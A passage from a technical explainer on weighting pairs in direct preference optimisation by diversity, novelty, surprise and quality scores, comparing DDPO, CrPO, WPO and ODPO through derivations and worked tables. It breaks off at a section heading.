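When a prompt has two responses, their deviations are equal, so both become 0.5. Their sum is 1, and the last step gives each a weight of $2 \times 0.5 / 1 = 1$. This leaves the loss unchanged, so DDPO is identical to plain DPO on such prompts. An implementation should treat nearly equal deviations as equal, because a rounding difference would otherwise produce weights of 0 and 2.

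This case is common. The training prompts had a mean of 4.4 responses, but at least half had exactly two, since the median was two and none had fewer. These prompts held between 23% and 34% of all the training responses, as calculated from the quartiles and totals that Chung and colleagues report. The diversity score had no effect on that part of the data, so DDPO's effect came from the remaining prompts.

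The weights of all responses to a prompt sum to $n$, but only the winners' weights enter the loss. Suppose four responses have deviations of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, which give weights of 0, 0.57, 1.14 and 2.29. Chung and colleagues tried to use each response in only one pair, so four responses make two pairs, which have a total weight of 2 under plain DPO. Under DDPO, the total is 3.43 if the two most unusual responses won and 0.57 if the two most ordinary did. Over a whole dataset, these differences average out if winning is unrelated to deviation. If readers tend to vote for conventional stories, DDPO's total weight is lower than DPO's.

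### Scaling per prompt or over the dataset

Ismayilzada and colleagues normalise each of CrPO's scores to between 0 and 1 before combining them. This probably means min-max scaling, although their paper doesn't give a formula or specify whether the minimum and maximum come from one prompt or from the whole dataset. The "prompt-level granularity" mentioned in the paper refers to the responses that the novelty and diversity formulas compare with a winner, not to the normalisation.

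The choice can change the weights considerably. Suppose the dataset has two prompts with three winners each. One asks for a use for a brick and gets similar answers, and the other asks for a story and gets varied ones.

| Prompt | Deviations | Scaled per prompt | Scaled over the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brick | 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 |
| Story | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 |

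Per-prompt scaling gives both prompts a total weight of 1.5. Scaling over the dataset gives the story prompt 2.4 and the brick prompt 0.3, so the stories count eight times as much. Even the most conventional story then outweighs the most unusual use for a brick. The model would learn mainly from the kinds of task that score highly, and less from the difference between ordinary and unusual answers to the same prompt.

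This matters in practice for CrPO's data because the 142 prompts range from word associations and metaphors to essays and short stories. It matters most for quality, because a reward model's scores have no common zero point across prompts. Per-prompt scaling removes that problem, but scaling over the whole dataset would not.

Per-prompt scaling has drawbacks too. It gives the worst winner in an excellent set a score of 0 and the best winner in a dull set a score of 1. It is also unreliable when a prompt has few winners. In the CrPO data, the five prompts about the consequences of an imagined event have about 2,170 pairs each, but the metaphor prompts have about 13 each and the word-association prompts have about four. A prompt with only one distinct winner would need a special rule like DDPO's 0.5, and the CrPO paper doesn't give one.

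The released data weakly suggest that CrPO scaled the scores separately for each prompt. In the file from CNCL-Penn-State, each of the four score columns runs from 0 to 1, which is compatible with either method. But one of the ten pizzeria winners has a surprise score of 0. Per-prompt scaling gives a 0 to the lowest winner for every prompt, whereas scaling over the dataset gives a 0 only to the lowest winner in the whole dataset and any that tie with it. Most of the other pizzeria winners score around 0.5, which would be surprisingly high if one extreme perplexity somewhere in the dataset had set the maximum.

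Both observations favour scaling within some smaller group, but ten rows are too few to settle the question. That group could be the prompt or the source dataset. The release draws on 43 source datasets, and Ismayilzada and colleagues scaled the human creativity ratings to their range of 10 to 50 separately within each one. They might have scaled the automatic scores the same way. Anyone reproducing CrPO would therefore need to check the code or try both methods.

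The CrPO paper doesn't mention a final step like DDPO's, which makes the weights sum to the number of responses, so its statement that CrPO with only the diversity score, at an injection weight of 1, is the same as DDPO needs qualifying. The two losses have the same form, but deviations of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 would give weights of 0, 0.25 and 1 in CrPO, even with per-prompt scaling, and 0, 0.6 and 2.4 in DDPO. The DDPO weights for this prompt are 2.4 times the CrPO weights, which works much like a change in the size of the training steps. This factor differs from prompt to prompt, however, so the two methods also divide influence among prompts differently.

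The dataset also allows a CrPO winner to appear in up to ten pairs, and the winner's weight counts in each one. A response with a middling score and ten pairs can therefore influence training more than one with a top score and a single pair.

### Sums and products

CrPO combines the scaled scores in a weighted sum. With $\delta$, $\nu$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ now standing for the scaled diversity, novelty, surprise and quality of the winner, the pair weight is

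$$w = \lambda_d \delta + \lambda_n \nu + \lambda_s \xi + \lambda_q \gamma$$

In the main experiments, the injection weights λ were 1 for every score in use and 0 for the others. Because the scores are summed, a high score on one property can make up for a low score on another. A winner that scores 0.6 on all four properties has a pair weight of 2.4, and so does a winner with scores of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0. A response can therefore have the lowest quality in the set and still get the same weight as one with moderate scores on every property.

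DDPO uses a product when it combines semantic deviation, which concerns content, with style deviation. After min-max scaling, it takes the geometric mean:

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \sqrt{\tilde{\delta}_{i,\text{sem}} \; \tilde{\delta}_{i,\text{sty}}}$$

It then rescales the results to sum to $n$ as before. A geometric mean favours balanced scores. It is 0.6 for four scores of 0.6, but 0.52 for 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, which have the same arithmetic mean. If any score is zero, the geometric mean is zero and the pair drops out of training.

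Min-max scaling always creates zeros unless all the scores are equal, and combining two scaled scores can create more. The next table shows an extreme case, in which the response with the most unusual content has the most ordinary style, and vice versa.

| Response | Semantic | Style | Geometric mean | Final weight | Weight if averaged instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual style, ordinary content | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |
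| Middling in both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.00 | 0.82 |
| Unusual content, ordinary style | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.09 |

The geometric mean gives all the weight to the middling response, although a method for promoting diversity should presumably value the other two. An ordinary average gives the middling response the least weight. If semantic and style deviation are independent and a prompt has four responses, the geometric mean gives a weight of zero to 44% of them on average, compared with 25% when DDPO uses only one kind of deviation. For 12 responses, the figures are 16% and 8%. Chung and colleagues suspected that zero weights lowered quality when prompts had few responses, and a minimum weight of 0.1 largely restored it.

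The better rule depends on what the scores are for. A product matches the psychologists' requirement that creative work be new, surprising and valuable at the same time, whereas a sum lets a high surprise score make up for a low value score. But a single score of zero makes the whole product zero, and the formulas are unreliable. For example, an unprecedented idea with an average word spread gets a novelty score of zero. In a sum, that error reduces the response's weight by at most one quarter of the maximum.

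CrPO's data also make adding the scores less risky. Ismayilzada and colleagues removed responses that humans rated below 20 for creativity and required the winner to beat the loser by a margin of 5, so even a winner with a low automatic quality score has satisfied human raters to some extent. A developer without such ratings has a stronger reason to multiply the scores instead, preferably with a small positive minimum for each score so that one mistaken zero can't remove a pair.

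Sums and products also respond differently to scale. Multiplying one score by 10 makes it dominate a sum, but in a product it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which DDPO's final step cancels. Products therefore work with scores of different ranges, as long as the scores are never negative and have a meaningful zero. Min-max scaling doesn't provide a meaningful zero, since its zero marks only the lowest-scoring response in the set.

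### Dilution by added scores

Adding scores together makes the pair weights more equal. Suppose $k$ independent scores each have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Their sum has mean $k\mu$, but its standard deviation is only $s\sqrt{k}$, because high values of one score often coincide with low values of another. The relative spread of the weights, meaning their standard deviation divided by their mean, is therefore

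$$\frac{s\sqrt{k}}{k\mu} = \frac{s}{\mu\sqrt{k}}$$

Combining four scores gives half the relative spread of a single score. The table assumes scores distributed evenly between 0 and 1. Its last column compares two winners, one with the highest novelty score and one with the lowest, when both are average on every other score.

| Number of scores | Relative spread, sum | Relative spread, geometric mean | Weight of most novel ÷ least novel (sum) |
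|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 1.7 |

The least novel winner has no influence when novelty is the only score, but it has 60% of the most novel winner's influence when CrPO adds all four scores with equal injection weights. Training is then much closer to plain DPO, which gives every pair the same weight. A model trained with four scores could therefore show less novelty than one trained with novelty alone, even if novelty does not conflict with the other properties. Raising novelty's injection weight to 3 restores the ratio in the last column to 3, but also dilutes the other scores further.

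Real scores are unlikely to be independent. Compared with independent scores, the weights keep more of their spread if the scores tend to rise together, and less if one tends to fall as another rises. Surprise and quality may well be negatively correlated, because garbled text has high perplexity and should get a low score from a reward model. If two scores had equal mean and spread and a correlation of −1, their sum would be the same for every winner, and the weights would have no effect on the balance between pairs.

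A score can also dilute the others even if it varies little. Based on novelty alone, two winners with novelty scores of 0.2 and 1.0 have weights in a ratio of 1 to 5. If both have a quality score of 0.6, adding quality makes the weights 0.8 and 1.6, a ratio of 1 to 2.

Equal injection weights don't give the scores equal influence when their spreads differ. Min-max scaling gives every score the same range, but one outlier can leave most of a score's values bunched near zero. A bunched score with a standard deviation of 0.05 contributes only about 3% as much variance to the sum as an evenly spread one with a standard deviation of 0.29. To equalise their influence, a developer can divide each score by its standard deviation before adding them, or use ranks, which have the same spread for every score if there are no ties.

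## Multiplying each pair's loss by a score

Once a developer has a pair weight, applying it takes one multiplication. Let $z = \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(x, y_l)$ be the gap between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards, so that the DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(z)$. DDPO multiplies this loss by the winner's normalised deviation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DDPO}} = -\,\delta(y_w) \, \log \sigma(z)$$

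CrPO multiplies it by the weighted sum of the winner's four scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CrPO}} = -\big(\lambda_d \delta + \lambda_n \nu + \lambda_s \xi + \lambda_q \gamma\big) \log \sigma(z)$$

Both methods minimise the average loss over all pairs. Setting $\lambda_d = 1$ and the other injection weights to 0 turns the second loss into the first, apart from the difference in normalisation.

The score in these losses is a fixed number that software computes before training begins. It isn't a separate reward that the model earns for its own output, because neither method scores the model's own text during training. Adding the score to the loss, as in $-\log \sigma(z) + \delta$, would achieve nothing, since the score doesn't depend on the model's parameters and so vanishes from the gradient. Multiplying by a pair weight $w$ does change the gradient:

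$$\nabla_\theta \big(w \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big) = w \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$$

For a single pair, the update keeps its direction and changes only in size, so no positive weight can make training favour the loser.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead uses weights that express how reliable each label is. A pair's influence on the update is proportional to $w - \tfrac{1}{2}$, so a weight of 1 gives the ordinary DPO update, a weight of one half gives none, and a lower weight pushes the model towards the response labelled as the loser. This reversal makes sense if the label is probably wrong. In DDPO, a low deviation is not evidence of a wrong label, so it does not justify reversing the pair.

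In the DPO gradient, the pair weight multiplies the factor $\sigma(-z)$, which starts at one half for every pair and shrinks as the gap widens. Two pairs with weights of 2.4 and 0.6, as in the earlier DDPO example with three responses, therefore start with pulls of 1.2 and 0.3. The heavier pair's gap has to reach 1.95 before its pull falls to 0.3, the lighter pair's starting value.

### The optimum when judges disagree

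Suppose judges compare responses A and B many times and prefer A in a share $p$ of the comparisons. The data then contain the pair in both orders. Pairs that A won have weight $w_A$, and pairs that B won have weight $w_B$. If $z$ is the gap of A over B, the average loss is

$$-\,p \, w_A \log \sigma(z) - (1 - p) \, w_B \log \sigma(-z)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gap:

$$z^* = \log \frac{p}{1 - p} + \log \frac{w_A}{w_B}$$

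The first term is the plain DPO solution. The second is the effect of the weights, which multiply the odds by $w_A / w_B$. A 70% preference for A means odds of 7 to 3. If A has twice B's weight, the odds become 14 to 3, and the model learns a preference of 82%.

| Judges who prefer A | Learned, equal weights | Learned, A has twice the weight | Learned, A has four times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
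| 40% | 40% | 57% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 97% |

The first row shows the price. Most judges prefer B, but the model learns to prefer A because A has the higher score.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the same shift, as the logarithm of the ratio between the weights for the two orders, but uses it to cancel the effect of wrong labels. Suppose the true preference for A is 80%, but one label in ten is flipped. A then wins 74% of the time in the data, and a weight ratio of about 1.4 in A's favour would restore the 80%. A creativity score uses the same mechanism with no error to correct, so it deliberately moves the model away from the judges' preferences.

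Guo and colleagues split the DPO loss, averaged over all comparisons, into two parts. One part raises the log-probability of each response that wins more than half of its comparisons and lowers that of the others. The other part keeps the model near the reference model and doesn't depend on the labels. Repeating their algebra with winner weights shows that the weights change the one-half threshold at the start of training. A response with twice its rivals' weight is pushed up if it wins more than a third of its comparisons, and one with four times the weight needs to win more than a fifth. A response with half its rivals' weight needs to win more than two thirds.

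Neither the DDPO paper nor the CrPO paper works out the optimum for the model as a whole, but the derivation is short. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating B equal the difference between their hidden rewards, $r(A) - r(B)$. The best gap is therefore

$$z^* = \big[r(A) + \log w_A\big] - \big[r(B) + \log w_B\big]$$

Every response thus acts as if its reward were $r + \log w$, whichever response it meets. Replacing $r$ with this sum in the formula for DPO's ideal model gives

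$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta} \; w(y)^{1/\beta}$$

This result requires a weight that depends only on the winner, enough comparisons in both orders, and a model flexible enough to represent the solution.

Multiplying the loss by $w$ is therefore equivalent, at the optimum, to adding $\log w$ to the reward. Because of the logarithm, only the ratio between weights matters, so weights of 0.05 and 0.1 separate two responses as much as weights of 0.5 and 1 do. If a developer added the raw scores to the reward instead, the second pair would separate the responses ten times as much as the first. A weight of zero, which min-max scaling often produces, is equivalent to a reward of minus infinity, so the ideal model would never produce a response that had zero weight and sometimes lost to one with a positive weight.

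The exponent $1/\beta$ makes the effect very large when β is small. At β = 0.1, the value Chung and colleagues used, a weight ratio of 2 multiplies the relative probability of the two responses by $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The ratio of 4 between weights of 2.4 and 0.6 multiplies it by about a million. At β = 0.5, the same ratios multiply it by only 4 and 16.

The factor of 1,024 applies to the probability of a whole response, so in a story of 500 tokens, each token would need to become only about 1.4% more likely on average.

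### Why real training runs don't reach it

Real training runs miss this optimum mainly because their data don't contain disagreements about the same pair. Overall ratings or vote totals decide the winners, so each pair occurs in only one order, and $p = 1$ in the formula. The first term is then infinite, so the best gap is infinite for every positive weight, and nothing in the data makes the model stop at 82%.

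Training instead ends after a set number of epochs, or passes through the data. Chung and colleagues trained for three epochs and Ismayilzada and colleagues for one. With 42,058 pairs and at least 64 pairs per update, CrPO training took at most about 660 updates.

Measurements of ordinary DPO suggest that gaps stay modest during runs of this kind. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked the product $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ while training an 8-billion-parameter model. This product is 0.25 at a gap of zero and approaches zero as the gap grows. After the first 83 updates of plain DPO, it averaged 0.237 over the rest of the run, which is what a uniform gap of about 0.46 would give. The DPO factor at that gap is 0.39, not far below its initial 0.5. If gaps are similar in DDPO, the pair weights vary far more than the DPO factor does, so they largely determine which pairs influence training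 most.

A simplified calculation shows how the weight's influence changes over time. Suppose each pair has its own parameter, so that pairs don't affect one another, and each pair's gap $z$ grows at the rate $w \, \sigma(-z)$, where $w$ is the pair's weight. If the gap starts at zero, then after time $t$ it satisfies $z + e^z = 1 + wt$.

| Training time | Gap at weight 0.6 | Gap at weight 2.4 | Ratio | Difference |
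|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 3.9 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 3.3 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.67 | 3.09 | 1.8 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 4.04 | 5.46 | 1.4 | 1.42 |

Early on, the ratio of the gaps is close to the ratio of the weights, so the model learns the heavier pair almost four times as fast. Later the lighter pair partly catches up, and the difference between the gaps settles near $\log 4$, or 1.39. A weight ratio of 4 shifts the optimum by the same amount when judges disagree. A plain pair with a weight of 1 has a gap of 0.44 at time 1, so Qu and colleagues' measurements correspond roughly to the second row. At that stage, the weight mainly determines which pairs the model learns first and most strongly.

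However, a language model shares its parameters among all pairs, so the 82% formula is still partly relevant. Suppose that stories written as letters beat ordinary narratives in 70% of the pairs that contain one of each. Each kind of story then wins some of the time, even though every individual pair appears in only one order. A model that could learn only the difference between letters and narratives would settle at a 70% preference for letters under plain DPO. If winning letters had twice the weight of winning narratives, it would settle at 82%. This shift could carry over to new prompts, whereas a wider gap between two particular stories would not by itself change what the model writes elsewhere.

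### Weights that belong to the pair

The shift occurs only if the weight depends on which response wins. A weight that is the same either way has a different effect. Suppose A wins 70 of 100 comparisons with B.

| Weighting | Total weight of A's wins | Total weight of B's wins | Learned preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Winner's weight: 2 for A, 1 for B | 140 | 30 | 82% |
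| Pair's weight: 1.7 whoever wins | 119 | 51 | 70% |

The last two rows have the same total weight of 170, but only the winner's weight changes the learned preference. The pair's weight makes this comparison count more relative to others, as extra data would. DDPO and CrPO have both effects, because a high-scoring winner also increases the total weight.

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives each pair its own weight. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that pairs more compatible with the current model get larger weights, so that learning from a fixed dataset resembles learning from the model's own output. The weights change during training, so the software has to treat them as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, training could lower the loss by shrinking these weights. DDPO and CrPO avoid this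 problem because their scores are fixed in advance.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO's weights correct the mismatch between the data and the model only if the model after supervised fine-tuning gives every response the same probability, which no useful language model does. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments, so a weighting scheme can help even when its theoretical justification fails. But WPO's success doesn't support CrPO's surprise weights, because WPO favours text to which the current model assigns high probability, while CrPO's surprise score favours winners to which another model assigns low probability. If anything, it suggests that surprise weights have a downside.

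A weight that belongs to the pair can still change the final model if it isn't flexible enough to satisfy all the preferences. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO fits the true rewards as closely as it can using the implicit rewards that the model can represent. In this fit, each comparison is weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so multiplying a pair's loss by a weight has the same effect as multiplying its count by that weight. If the model can match the true rewards perfectly, the counts don't affect the result. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so a perfect match is unlikely.

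Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter $\theta$. The responses have probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so the model can make the first response more likely only by making the second, which is the best, less likely. Training starts from equal probabilities. Solving the example for β = 1, with unlimited data and no wrong labels, gives these results:

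| Weight on comparing responses 1 and 3 | Probability of response 1 | Probability of response 2 | Probability of response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| 3.65 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |

The other two comparisons keep a weight of 1. Response 1 usually beats response 3, so extra weight on that comparison raises response 1 at the expense of response 2. At a weight of about 3.65, training has no effect. Above that, the model prefers the second-best response to the best one, and its average reward falls below the 2.00 it had before training.

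Weight ratios of this size are ordinary in DDPO, where deviations of 0.3 and 0.6 gave a ratio of 4 in the earlier example. But a one-parameter model is an extreme case, and Gopalan and colleagues' example shows only that such reversals are possible, not how often they occur in a model with billions of parameters.

Weights can also affect how quickly training converges. In *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025) analyse sampling some pairs more often, which on average has the same effect as giving them more weight. They conclude that training converges faster if it favours pairs whose responses differ widely in both reward and model probability, with both differences in the same direction. Their printed theorem limits the sampling multiplier to between 0 and 1, which would make such pairs rarer and weaken the guarantee. The conclusion therefore needs a multiplier above 1.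 Even with that correction, the result doesn't imply that DDPO or CrPO trains faster, because neither method weights pairs by how widely their responses differ in reward or probability.

### A factor common to all pairs

Multiplying every pair weight by the same constant has little effect under Adam, the optimiser that developers most often use for language models. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's recent gradients and a running average $v$ of their squares. It then changes the parameter by

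$$\Delta\theta = -\,\eta \, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the weights double, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ both double, and the change in the parameter stays almost the same. For example, two gradients of 0.02 and 0.04 have an average of 0.03 and a root mean square of 0.0316, which gives a ratio of 0.95. Gradients of 0.04 and 0.08 give the same ratio.

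The steering therefore comes mainly from the ratios between pair weights. This makes the CrPO variants easier to compare. If the scores have similar means, a model trained with four scores has pair weights averaging about four times those of a model trained with one, but under Adam its training steps are not four times as large.

The same reasoning applies to the injection weight when CrPO uses only one score. Raising $\lambda_n$ from 1 to 2 in a novelty-only loss doubles every pair weight and leaves the ratios between them unchanged, so it should make little difference under Adam. The experiments with varied injection weights can test this prediction. When CrPO uses two or more scores, changing their relative injection weights changes the ratios between pair weights.

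With gradient clipping, however, multiplying all the weights by the same factor can change training. To prevent unstable updates, training software often shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold, commonly 1, before Adam processes it. Suppose one batch of pairs has a gradient of length 0.5 and another has one of length 2. Clipping reduces the second to 1, which is still twice the length of the first. If all the weights are four times as large, the lengths become 2 and 8, and clipping reduces both to 1, removing the difference in length between the two batches' gradients.

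If the gradient exceeds the clipping threshold in nearly every batch, a common factor in the weights again stops mattering, but clipping also weakens the effect of the scores. In Qu and colleagues' plain DPO run, the average gradient length before clipping was about 30 in the first 83 updates and 90 afterwards. Clipping at a threshold of 1 would shorten most such gradients to length 1. A batch of unusual winners would then move the model no further than a batch of ordinary ones, and the weights would mainly change how much each pair counts relative to the others in its batch. In a batch with a single pair, a positive weight would make no difference.

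It is unclear how much this affected DDPO and CrPO, because gradient lengths depend on the training setup and neither paper gives a clipping threshold in its training details. Chung and colleagues used a batch size of 2 on six GPUs, which probably means 12 pairs per update, few enough for clipping to remove a noticeable part of the scores' effect. CrPO used batches of at least 64, which allow more comparison within a batch.

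Another exception arises if the loss contains a term that the score doesn't multiply, because increasing all the weights then strengthens the preference term relative to that term. Chung and colleagues avoided this when they applied deviation weights to odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which needs no reference model. ORPO's loss combines a term that raises the winner's log-probability with a term that compares the winner and loser. Chung and colleagues multiplied both terms by the deviation, so scaling all the weights doesn't change the balance between them.

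Adam doesn't cancel factors that differ between prompts, so the heavily weighted story prompts in the earlier example would still dominate the average gradient. Adam's running averages also cover many updates, so a batch with unusually high weights has more influence than the batches around it unless clipping prevents this.

### The neglected loser

Chung and colleagues weight each pair by the winner's deviation because, they argue, the purpose of a pair's loss is to teach the model the winning response's behaviour. But the weight multiplies both the upward push on the winner and the downward push on the loser. A large weight therefore widens the gap between them faster but, as in plain DPO, doesn't guarantee that a rare winner becomes more likely.

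The loser's own score never affects how hard training pushes it down relative to the winner. DDPO uses losers' deviations in its comparisons and normalisation, which can slightly change the winner's weight, but this does not protect an original loser from being pushed down. The table shows the initial push on the loser's log-probability, $\beta w / 2$, at β = 0.1.

| Winner | Loser | Pair weight | Downward push on the loser |
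|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary | Unusual | 0.6 | 0.03 |

In the first two rows, training pushes the unusual loser down exactly as hard as the ordinary one. It also pushes an unusual response down four times as hard for losing to another unusual response as for losing to an ordinary one. This is odd for a method meant to preserve variety, because a developer may want the model to keep a story that narrowly loses to another original story.

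The problem is less severe when a response appears in several pairs, as in CrPO's data. An answer with a human rating of 35 can beat one rated 25 and lose to others rated 40 and 45. Suppose the pair it wins has a weight of 2, and the pairs it loses have weights of 0.5 each because the winning answers are ordinary. At the start of training, the win pushes the answer up by 2 units and the losses push it down by 1 in total, so it rises. Under plain DPO, the win would push it up by 1 unit and the losses would push it down by 2, so it would fall. The weights can therefore change a response's overall direction even though they can't reverse any single pair.

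Chung and colleagues avoided reusing responses in DDPO because reuse had produced worse models in a pilot study. Most original losers therefore never appear as winners, and the loss only pushes them down.

One remedy is to choose pairs according to both responses. Diverse preference optimisation (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, selects highly diverse winners and less diverse losers. It leaves unusual losers out of training instead of lowering their probability, but it needs more data because it discards the responses it doesn't select.

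A developer could also keep every pair and weight it by the winner's score divided by the loser's, provided that all the scores are positive. If an unusual response has a score of 4 and an ordinary one has a score of 1, the pair's weight is 4 when the unusual response wins and 1/4 when it loses. If both responses score 4, the weight is 1. The ratio between the weights for the two orders is the square of the ratio between the scores, so under the formula for disagreeing judges, a score ratio of 2 would turn a 70% preference into 90% instead of 82%. Taking the square root of the quotient would restore the 82% and still give a pair less weight when the unusual response loses to an ordinary one. Neither the DDPO paper nor the CrPO paper tests such a weight.

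## Putting the score elsewhere in the objective

The pair weights in DDPO and CrPO use only the winner's score. Putting the difference between the two responses' scores inside the DPO loss uses the loser's score as well. Other methods give the score a loss term of its own, use it as a target for the gap between implicit rewards, or reward the model for text it writes during training.

### An offset inside the sigmoid

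Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, introduced ODPO, which subtracts an offset $m$ from the gap $z$ between the winner's and the loser's implicit rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ODPO}} = -\log \sigma(z - m), \qquad m = \alpha \, f\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the score, $f$ is an increasing function and α sets the strength. With α = 0, ODPO is plain DPO. The gradient weight on a plain DPO pair starts at 0.5. With an offset of 2, it starts at 0.88 and falls to 0.5 only when the gap reaches 2. Training therefore pushes harder and for longer on pairs with a large score difference.

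If $f$ leaves the score difference unchanged, the offset switches sign when the other response wins. Suppose that judges prefer A to B in a share $p$ of comparisons. Let $z$ be the gap of A over B, and let $m = \alpha(s_A - s_B)$. Each pair that A won contributes $-\log \sigma(z - m)$. In a pair that B won, the gap is $-z$ and the offset is $-m$. The average loss is therefore

$$-\,p \log \sigma(z - m) - (1 - p) \log \sigma\big(-(z - m)\big)$$

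This is the ordinary DPO loss with $z - m$ in place of $z$, so its minimum is at

$$z^* = \log \frac{p}{1 - p} + \alpha(s_A - s_B)$$

Pair weights of $w = e^{\alpha s}$ give the same best gap, because $\log(w_A / w_B)$ also equals $\alpha(s_A - s_B)$. Offsets and exponential pair weights thus have the same optimum. For the model as a whole, both add $\alpha s$ to the hidden reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \; e^{\,(r(x, y) + \alpha s(y))/\beta}$$

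For example, a 70% preference for A has log-odds of 0.85. An offset of 0.69 (log 2) raises this to 1.54, or a preference of 82%, the same as when A has twice B's weight. At that gap, the pulls from A's wins and B's wins balance under both methods, at 0.21 each with the offset (0.7 × 0.30 and 0.3 × 0.70) and 0.25 each with the weights.

The equivalence depends on the change of sign:

| Judges who prefer A | Weight 2 for A, 1 for B | Offset 0.69 if A wins, −0.69 if B wins | Offset 0.69 whoever wins |
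|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57% | 57% | 35% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 70% | 82% | 82% | 77% |

If a developer uses the absolute score difference as the offset, the offset is positive whichever response wins. It then exaggerates the majority's choice and does not favour A in particular.

### Differences during training

Two losses with the same optimum can train a model differently. At gap $z$, a pair weight $w$ gives a pull of $w/(1 + e^z)$, while an offset of $\log w$ gives $w/(w + e^z)$. The table compares them for a high-scoring and a low-scoring winner, each paired with a loser that scores 0.

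| Gap | Weight 4 | Offset 1.39 | Weight 1/4 | Offset −1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| 3 | 0.190 | 0.166 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

At the start, the weights make one pair count 16 times as much as the other, while the offsets make it count only 4 times as much. The two ratios converge as the gap grows, but if gaps average about 0.46, as Qu and colleagues' measurements of plain DPO suggest, the offsets' ratio is still only about 5. An offset therefore steers more gently than the equivalent weight in a run of ordinary length. It also limits outliers, because no pair's pull can exceed 1. The extreme DDPO weight of 9.8 in the earlier example gives a starting pull of 4.9, while the matching offset gives 0.91.

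Offsets also avoid several problems with normalisation. They work with negative scores, and a score of zero doesn't remove a pair from training. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the offset unchanged, which suits reward models because their outputs have no common zero point across prompts.

Adding several scores together inside the sigmoid also doesn't dilute any of them, whereas CrPO's weighted sum does. A novelty difference of 1 always shifts the best gap by the novelty score's own α, however many other scores the developer adds. The equivalent pair weight is the product $e^{\alpha_1 s_1} e^{\alpha_2 s_2} \cdots$.

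The developer has to choose α carefully because doubling all the offsets doubles the shift in the optimum, whereas multiplying all pair weights by the same factor changes little under Adam. With α = 1, a reward-model difference of 10 would multiply the odds by about 22,000 and overwhelm almost any human preference.

### What the ODPO experiments tested

Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm of the score difference as the offset. With $d = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ and α = 1, the loss becomes

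$$-\log \sigma(z - \log d) = \log\big(1 + d \, e^{-z}\big)$$

At the start of training, the pull is $d/(1 + d)$, which is 0.01 for a score difference of 0.01, 0.5 for a difference of 1 and 0.67 for a difference of 2. The logarithmic offset therefore removes almost all the pull of near-ties and only modestly increases the pull of pairs with large differences.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier for the scores. They compared the models' average sentiment and KL divergence from the reference model across many values of β. They counted a run among the best if no other run had both higher average sentiment and lower divergence. ODPO produced all of the best runs with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. On toxic prompts, ODPO trained with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs cut toxicity almost in half, while plain DPO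 barely reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods were closer.

ODPO's advantage over DPO was smaller in summarisation. On 100 test prompts, ODPO won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of direct comparisons at five sampling temperatures.

Varying α gave the expected trade-off. The models with the highest sentiment scores had α = 1, and smaller values kept models closer to the reference. The logarithm also helped. With it, models reached a score of about 0.8 at a divergence of 0.4, whereas with raw score differences they needed a divergence of about 1.

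In all three tasks, however, the winner was by definition the response with the higher score. The experiments show that the size of a preference is useful information, but they do not test a score that is sometimes higher for the loser, as novelty or deviation would be.

### Balancing labels against other reward models

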